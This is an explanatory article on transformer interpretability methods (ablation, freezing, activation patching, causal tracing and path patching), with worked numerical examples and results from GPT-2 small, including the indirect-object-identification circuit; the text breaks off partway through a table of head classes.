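# Activation patching, gradient-based and weight-based analysis of transformers

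## What ablation and freezing show about a transformer

Activation patching, gradient-based analysis and weight-based analysis are three families of methods for studying how a transformer produces its output. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Anyone who has the model's files can read all its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and record every intermediate value it computes on a given text, but one can learn little from these numbers alone. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from them how the model works. Researchers in the field often start with two simpler tools, ablation and freezing, and use the three families of methods to address questions that these tools leave open. Ablation replaces the value that one part of the model computes with a value that carries no information about the input. Freezing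 holds a part at its value from an earlier run while something else in the model changes.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. It is much smaller than current models, and researchers have long used it as a test case. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output.

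There are 12 layers, and each consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, the older and simpler kind of neural network). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two additions. If x is the residual stream that enters the layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's attention heads, then

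x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ is what the next layer receives.

Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights add up to 1. The head then computes a value vector of 64 numbers at each position, takes the weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which turns the 64 numbers back into 768. An MLP works at one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the 3,072 resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention layer and each MLP.

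After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The computation from tokens to logits is called the forward pass. A backward pass works backward from a single number computed from the logits, using the chain rule to find how fast that number would change with a small change in any weight or intermediate value. Developers use backward passes to train models, but researchers can also use them to study a finished model.

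A component here is any part of the model whose output a researcher can read and change, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. An activation is the value a component produces on one input at one token position. Heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Ferrando and colleagues point out that each logit then splits into one contribution from each of these terms, if one treats the scale factor of the last normalisation as a constant.

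Researchers usually track a behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used sentences that break off just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The subtraction also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally, such as that of a head that makes names in general more likely after "to".

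### Ablation and the choice of a replacement value

To ablate a head, a researcher runs the model on a set of prompts and records the logit difference, then runs the same prompts again while overwriting the head's output. The rest of the forward pass uses the altered value, and the drop in logit difference measures the head's importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of BERT, another early language model, and found that most contributed little. Testing every head in a model with L layers of H heads takes L × H evaluations, which is also 144 for GPT-2 small.

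A head's 64 numbers must be overwritten before the output matrix mixes them with those of the other eleven heads. Zeroing 64 of the 768 channels after the mixing removes a slice of all twelve heads and leaves most of the intended one in place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports this error in an existing piece of code and compares it with the corrected version on a task of copying a repeated word sequence. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of a set of arithmetic prompts. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and when it is near 100%, removing a head can change the model's confidence considerably without changing any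 answer. Log-probability can register a head's effect in both cases.

Choosing what to replace the head's output with is harder. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero. They note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant term, which zeroing removes along with whatever the head computed about the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output on an input as its mean over some reference set plus its deviation from that mean. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation substitutes the mean and so removes only the deviation. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on another, randomly drawn input, so the replacement is at least a value the head really produces.

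The results of mean ablation also depend on which sentences the mean is taken over. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, because a mean over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task.

The choice of ablation method can reverse which of two heads looks more important. Suppose that head A adds 5 to the logit difference on every prompt, while head B adds 3 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half. If importance is the average squared change in the logit difference, zero ablation gives A a score of 25 and B a score of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so A looks five times as important. Under mean ablation, A scores 0 because its contribution always equals its mean, while B scores 1 because its contribution always differs from its mean of 2 by 1. Resampling doubles B's score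 to 2, because half of the draws match the original value and the other half differ from it by 2.

| Replacement value | Head A | Head B | Head B behind a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Resampled | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best constant | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the last column, B affects the logit difference only through a neuron that outputs the amount by which B exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the others. Replacing B with zero, its mean or a resampled value gives an error of 0.5 in each case. Setting B to 2.5 makes the neuron output 0.5 on every prompt, which halves the error.

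Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), make the search for such a constant into a method. Optimal ablation replaces component A with

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X; A = a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the model's output on an input X from the task, M(X; A = a) is its output with A held at a, L is a measure of the distance between the two outputs, and E is the average over inputs. No formula yields a\* in general, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If everything after the component is linear and L is squared distance, the best constant is the mean itself, which is why the two rows agree for heads A and B in the table and part company once a threshold comes in.

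They argue for the method by distinguishing two ways an ablation does damage: it can delete information the model needed, or it can "spoof" later components by feeding them false information. Consider a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels that depends entirely on one component. If the component's information is deleted, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the loss (here the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) is log 2, about 0.69. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Only the loss from deletion measures how much the component's information was worth. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a replacement that is independent of the input, so the expected loss of each is an average over the losses of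 constants. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so none of these methods does less damage than the best constant, and any damage beyond that must come from spoofing.

The loss depends heavily on what replaces a component's output. On the sentences about Mary and John, the average loss over the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small was 0.0584 with zero ablation, 0.0559 with resample ablation, 0.0405 with mean ablation and 0.0035 with optimal ablation, which uses the best constant. The methods also rank the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the results of taking each component's value from the same sentence with different names, which changes little besides the relevant information. The correlation with these results was 0.590 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

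Under optimal ablation, the constant chosen to do the least harm may activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks. A low importance score is therefore good evidence that the model can do without the component's computation, but weaker evidence that the intact model does not use it. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement value, and an importance score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because more components had to stay in the reduced model to keep its performance. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero ablation because the mean-based variants that were practical to run often separated groups of heads only weakly. *How Much Do Circuits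 Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

### Freezing, and the two kinds of effect

After an ordinary ablation, every later component recomputes, so the measured drop combines the ablated component's own effect with the later components' responses. Freezing the later components separates the two. For example, suppose components A, B and C form a chain at the last token position, and each adds its output to the logit difference. On some prompt, A adds 4, B adds half of A's output (2), and C adds half the sum of A's and B's outputs (3), so the logit difference is 9. If A is set to zero and B and C recompute, they also output zero, and the logit difference drops by 9. If B and C are instead held at 2 and 3, it drops by 4, which is A's direct contribution.

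| With A at zero | B | C | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B and C frozen | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Only C frozen | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only B frozen | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The drop of 9 is A's total effect on the output, through every route. The drop of 4 is its direct effect, through the residual stream alone. The remaining 5 is indirect, and the last two rows show that 2 goes through B straight to the output, 2 goes through C without B, and 1 goes through B and then C.

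McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the general definitions. Let Y be the output score on a fixed prompt, a the natural activation of A and a′ the replacement. Then

total effect = Y(A = a′) − Y(A = a)

direct effect = Y(A = a′, all other components at their original values) − Y(A = a)

A researcher can compute a component's direct effect on the logits without running the model a second time. They multiply the component's output by the unembedding matrix, freezing the scale factor of the final normalisation at its original value. Under zero ablation, this product gives the exact size of the direct effect. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction, because its influence must pass through at least one attention head to reach the last position.

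A component's direct effect can be larger than its total effect, even though ablating the component removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later ones. If C in the example wrote −(A + B), the logit difference would be 0 with or without A, so A would have a total effect of zero and a direct effect of 4. McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger, in part because later layers compensated for the ablated one. Measuring one effect is therefore no substitute for measuring the other, and a small drop after an ablation does not prove that the component did nothing.

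### Questions that remain after an ablation

An ablation measures how much the output depends on a component, for particular prompts and a particular replacement value. It does not show which information the component carries, because it removes everything the component writes at once. In Huang's corrected experiment, ablating the five heads that mattered most for copying lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average on prompts not used to select them, against 0.029 for five random heads. That effect was solid, but the evidence that the selected heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was only suggestive (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger run (p = 0.274). Part of the damage may have been general disruption, so Huang does not claim that these heads compute the copying.

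An ablation also doesn't show which component receives the information. Freezing can isolate a route, but the chain above took four runs for only three components, and Li and Janson count 32,491 connections between the heads, MLPs, input and output of GPT-2 small. Testing that model's 144 heads one by one takes little compute, but testing its 36,864 MLP neurons would take a separate forward pass for each neuron on every prompt. Finally, an ablation result is established only for the inputs tested. Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates, so ablations on those sentences can't establish what a head does with code or French text.

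Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a matched prompt, so the change in output reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Finer forms of the method limit the replacement to chosen connections. Gradient-based methods use the derivatives from a backward pass to estimate the effects of thousands of such replacements at once. Weight-based methods analyze the model's matrices, which are the same for every input, so they can suggest what a component could do with text the model has not been run on.

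## Activation patching: swapping internal states between two runs

To patch an activation, a researcher records its value while the model runs on one prompt and writes that value into a run on another prompt. As in an ablation, the new value overwrites the original, but it comes from a prompt that differs only in the detail under study. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis, because several research groups developed it from different starting points.

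### The procedure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher chooses a second prompt that differs in one key fact, such as "The Louvre is in", and decides which activations to swap, such as the outputs of the MLP layers. They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite one activation, say the output of the sixth MLP at the last token of "Colosseum", with the saved value. The rest of the run uses the altered value. The logits for "Rome" and "Paris" usually end up between their values in the two unpatched runs, and how far they move measures the effect of the patch.

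The prompt that shows the behaviour is the clean prompt, and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. Both need the same number of tokens, because a value saved at the fifth token has to go back in at the fifth token. Researchers repeat the patched run for every layer and token position, using one forward pass each time, and usually draw the resulting grid of effects as a heatmap.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the whole residual stream first, then moving on to single heads, MLPs and neurons once the coarse sweep has narrowed the search. The edges of a residual-stream heatmap are predictable. If the prompts differ in one token, copying the clean vector at that token into the corrupted run before the first layer makes the two runs identical, which fully restores the clean answer. Copying the final vector at the last position also fully restores the answer, because the next-token logits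 depend only on that vector. The layers in between are informative because they show where the information leaves the changed token and where it reaches the last position.

### The formula and a worked example

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a patch with the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for setting a variable by force instead of observing the value it happens to take. Let M(x) be the model's logits on prompt x, n(x) the activation of component n on that prompt, and L a score computed from the logits, such as the logit difference. Then

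I(n; x_clean, x_corrupt) = L( M(x_clean | do(n ← n(x_corrupt))) ) − L( M(x_clean) )

The first term is the score on the clean prompt when n takes its value from the corrupted prompt and everything after n is recomputed. The second is the ordinary clean score. One pair of prompts may be unusual, so Kramár and colleagues average I over many pairs and define the component's contribution as the absolute value of that average. A head that raises the score on half of the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half has a contribution of zero. The formula also applies to a set of components overwritten together, and swapping the two prompts gives the effect of a patch in the opposite direction.

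Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts, since some pairs have a much larger gap between the clean and corrupted scores than others. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide by that gap. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, where the model prefers the other answer. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises it from −1.0 to 1.8. Then

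normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.8 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.7

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. The effects of different components need not add up to 1. Patching an early head also changes the outputs of later heads, so the same part of the gap can count towards several components.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out two weaknesses of the normalised effect. A patched run can overshoot the clean score or fall below the corrupted one, which gives values above 1 or below 0. The denominator can also be close to zero. If the corrupted logit difference in the example were 2.9, a patch that raised it by only 0.3 would get a normalised effect of 3. The survey mentions a newer variant that always stays between 0 and 1.

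### What a matched prompt isolates, and what it hides

When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation hurts performance if the model needs any of this information. Patching lets the researcher choose which part to change. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark, while using "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the ..." shows where the model determines which attribute to look up.

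Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" on any English prompt, plus 1 if the landmark is the Colosseum and minus 1 if it is the Louvre. It then adds 5 on the Colosseum prompt and 3 on the Louvre prompt. Zeroing its output on the Colosseum prompt lowers the logit difference by 5. Patching in its output from the Louvre prompt lowers the difference by only 2, which is the part that depends on the landmark. Mean ablation would also keep the constant 4, but if the mean is taken over mixed texts, it would remove much more than the information about landmarks.

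If a component has the same activation on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that represent that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country. A patching effect of zero is therefore evidence only about the difference between the two prompts, and the component may still matter for the task.

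A researcher can corrupt the same sentence in several ways, and each tests something different. The clean prompt in the table is the sentence about Mary and John from the ablation experiments. It has the form "John and Mary … John", and the correct answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted prompt | Change | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name is now "John", in first place | The identity and position of the right name |
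| Mary and John … Mary | The right name is now "John", still in second place | The identity of the right name only |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The fact that a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names are new and none occurs twice | Every component that handles the names |

Zhang and Nanda tested how much this choice matters. Wang and colleagues had already identified by other means the heads of GPT-2 small that take part in the task. Three of these are "name mover" heads, which attend from the last token to a name and copy it to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and scored patches by logit difference, they detected only one name mover. When they changed the first two names instead, nearly every variant of the method detected all three. Changing the second "John" alters which name is right, while changing the first two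 names alters what the name movers copy.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers can copy activations in either direction. In noising, they copy corrupted activations into the clean run and look for patches that break the behaviour. In denoising, they copy clean activations into the corrupted run and look for patches that restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, and they demonstrate this with a circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds directly into the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. C combines them with either AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, or OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

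| Rule for C | Noising A alone (B stays at 1) | Denoising A alone (B stays at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | C falls from 1 to 0, so the patch reveals A | C stays at 0, so the patch misses A |
| A OR B | C stays at 1, so the patch misses A | C rises from 0 to 1, so the patch reveals A |

B behaves like A, and noising and denoising both find C. Noising finds both inputs of an AND but misses the redundant inputs of an OR, and denoising does the reverse. Transformers contain approximate versions of both gates. A head that works only if an earlier head has worked resembles an AND, while a head with a backup that takes over when it fails resembles an OR. Backups usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from McGrath and colleagues, which would leave about 30% of the original effect detectable by noising.

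If noising an activation breaks the behaviour, its clean value was necessary for that behaviour. If denoising an activation restores the behaviour, its clean value was sufficient in a run that otherwise used the corrupted prompt. Neither result implies the other. Each input to an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient, and the reverse is true for an OR gate. These conclusions apply only to the prompts tested.

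A component that is sufficient in this sense may be only the last stage of a long computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" in response to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps, and restoring it makes the head unnecessary.

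To check a complete circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside it at once and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components S on this principle. Necessity is 1 minus the fraction of the original score that remains when S has replacement values, and sufficiency is the fraction that remains when everything outside S has them. If the logit difference is 3.0 in the full model, 0.6 after replacing S and 2.4 after replacing everything else, both scores are 0.8. They caution that strict necessity and strict sufficiency are both hard to achieve, because models often have redundant routes to the same answer. A set that leaves out a backup route can score low on necessity even if it contains the main mechanism. These tests don't show which connections carry the effect between components. Researchers test that by patching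 single connections.

### Where the method came from

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted mediation analysis, a technique from causal inference. In the standard example, a drug affects a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through the aspirin, the mediator, from the rest of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues treated a word in the prompt as the drug and a neuron or an attention head as the aspirin.

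They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word was to raise the ratio more than ninetyfold. To find the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" while holding a neuron at its value for "nurse". To find the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and gave the neuron its value for "man", which is an activation patch. These terms describe effects of the word, whereas the direct and total effects measured by ablation are effects of a component. The indirect effect of a word through a head matches the head's own total effect, because everything after the head is recomputed.

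Vig and colleagues patched the attention weights of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", taking the new values from the same sentence with "he". Patching 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads they selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from the effect of patching them all together by at most 11.3%, so the heads acted mostly independently on this task.

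A second line of work used swaps to test a complete hypothesis about an algorithm. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used them to test whether a model based on BERT had learned a specific procedure for handling negation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the logic with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores the sum at some location. On the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. The researcher then replaces the activation at that location with its value from the input (4, 5, 6). If the location holds x + y, the output must become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, whereas if it held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The hypothesis passes only if its prediction is right for every pair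 of inputs.

This test is stricter than checking whether the output changes, because the hypothesis predicts exactly what the new output will be. It is also stricter than using a probe, a separate classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. In a case study on logical inference between sentences, Geiger and colleagues found that a BERT-based model with 88% accuracy partly followed the causal structure of a logical procedure, while an older type of network with 46% accuracy did not.

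Later work extended the swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses it during training to give a network the causal structure its designers want. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers variables spread across many neurons. The researcher translates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and translates back. *PLOT* (2026), a method for finding the right places to intervene, still uses the do-operator to write the basic operation as the output on a "base" input with one part set to its value from a "source" input.

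Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to study where a model retrieves facts, a procedure they called causal tracing. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 statements that it completed correctly. They corrupted the subject of each statement, such as "The Space Needle", by adding random noise to its token embeddings instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, and it reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored one clean vector at a time. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token around layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop.

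Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring the attention layers recovered 1.6. When they froze the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention layers instead did not produce this difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token.

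The pattern was similar in GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, although early attention layers mattered more in both. The pattern did not hold for every sentence. For example, when the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. Meng and colleagues then edited facts in the layers they had identified by tracing, though researchers dispute whether tracing is a good way to choose which layers to edit.

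### Corrupting with noise or with another word

Random noise is convenient because it doesn't require a matching prompt. But Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation lowered the model's probability for the right answer too little for the effects of single patches to stand out. Noise also produces embeddings that did not occur in training, which could affect the results of the patches.

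Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on facts with both kinds of corruption. They built 145 pairs of prompts in which one subject replaces another, such as "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum", and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with a replaced subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, noise gave a peak two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda therefore do not call the results with noise false, but the layers that look important depend on the type of corruption.

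Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", these heads attended in the same way to the new correct name. When noise was added to that token, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean activations of the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference after word replacement (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise had evidently disrupted more than the information about which name was repeated. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and recommend word replacement wherever a suitable word with the same number of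 tokens exists.

Restoring several layers at once also exaggerates a peak. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise and compared the effect of patching neighbouring MLPs jointly to the sum of their separate effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues' MLP results are therefore evidence about groups of layers that work together, and do not show that any single layer retrieves the fact. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

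### Choosing the score

Components add to the logits, and probabilities depend on the logits exponentially, so the same contribution can change a probability by a lot or a little depending on where the logits started. If only two answers are possible, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73% when the difference starts at −1, but from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4. The first increase is nearly thirty times as large as the second.

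The choice of score can change which part of a prompt seems to matter. In their experiment on facts with word replacement, Zhang and Nanda compared the summed MLP effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when they scored by probability, but only 1.22 times when they scored by logit difference. With noise instead of word replacement, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under logit difference. Meng and colleagues, who emphasised the last token, had used probability.

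Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head counted as detected only if its effect was below about −0.027, and one of the two heads scored −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. Both heads were detectable in each case using the logit difference, because it has no lower limit.

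Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, but they warn that it can mislead. In the corrupted run the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the model can improve the score. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and the wrong one 11, and a patch disrupts the model so that both fall to 6. The logit difference rises from −1 to 0. If the clean run's logit difference is 3.0, the normalised effect is 0.25, although the patch restored no information about the answer. Checking the two logits separately would show that both fell.

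The alternatives also have drawbacks. The log-probability of the right answer barely changes once its probability is close to 1, and it also rises when a component makes names in general more likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the entire output with that of the clean run, so it detects both helpful and harmful components, but it also reflects changes unrelated to the task. The rank of the right answer changes only when its logit crosses another token's, so it can attribute the whole effect to the component that happens to cause the crossing.

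Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since each takes little computation once the patched run is complete, and trusting the logit difference most when the scores disagree. They recommend pairs of prompts with small differences while a researcher is still searching for components, because this makes it easier to tell what each component tracks. For testing a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly handles. Accuracy is a reasonable score for checking whether the model still gets the answer right at that stage.

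## Path patching: following a signal from one component to the next

An ordinary patch measures a component's effect through all routes, while path patching limits the patch to a chosen route. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A writes to the output directly, while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching either A or B changes the output in both structures, but patching only the direct connection from A to the output changes it only in the second.

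### Patching one connection

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of the sentences about Mary and John. They choose a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The measurement has four steps, and each takes one forward pass:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the sender's activation.
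2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of all heads.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time and overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the logit difference.

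The values saved in steps 1 and 2 can be reused, so testing n connections takes 2 + 2n runs for each pair of prompts. If the receiver is the final residual stream, step 3 already produces the patched logits, so step 4 is unnecessary.

Barez and colleagues write the effect of the connection from component i to component j on prompt x as

s_ij(x) = M( f(x) ) − M( f(x; e_ij ← h̃) )

where f is the model, M the score, and h̃ the replacement value sent along the connection e_ij. For a numerical example, take the earlier chain in which A adds 4 to the logit difference, B adds half of A's output, and C adds half the sum of the two, for a total of 9. Suppose that A's corrupted value is 2.

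| Patched connection | A's direct contribution | B | C | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| A to B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| A to C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The three separate drops add up to the total effect of 4.5 because every step in this chain is linear. In a transformer, the separate drops may not add up to the total effect because attention and MLPs are nonlinear.

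Wang and colleagues freeze only the attention heads and recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation in step 3. A "direct" connection between two heads therefore includes any route through the MLPs between them, which is broader than a direct effect through the residual stream alone.

Path patching can also find connections that patching one component at a time misses. In the toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", denoising single components finds only the last neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda show that restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the early head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring the answer back. With noising, one can corrupt every connection except those two and the one from the head to the neuron without losing the answer. Together, these results show how the circuit is connected.

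### Working backwards from the logits

To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification. To corrupt a prompt, they keep its sentence structure but use three unrelated names. They average each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Wang and colleagues began with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head at the last position as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, both numbers counted from zero), which are the name movers, lowered the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the model's internal vector for a name by each head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix.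 The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before any name has been repeated, so its keys were unlikely to explain the preference. They therefore chose the name movers' queries at the last position as receivers. Four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, had a large effect through these queries. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". An ordinary patch would have shown that these four heads matter, but not that they work by directing the name movers' attention. Wang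 and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that write to that position. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed four. Two attend to the first "John". The other two attend to the token after it and are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of B after "A B … A". The induction heads depend, through their keys, on two heads that copy information about each token to the next position. Searching through the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads with similar but less distinct attention patterns. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

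| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
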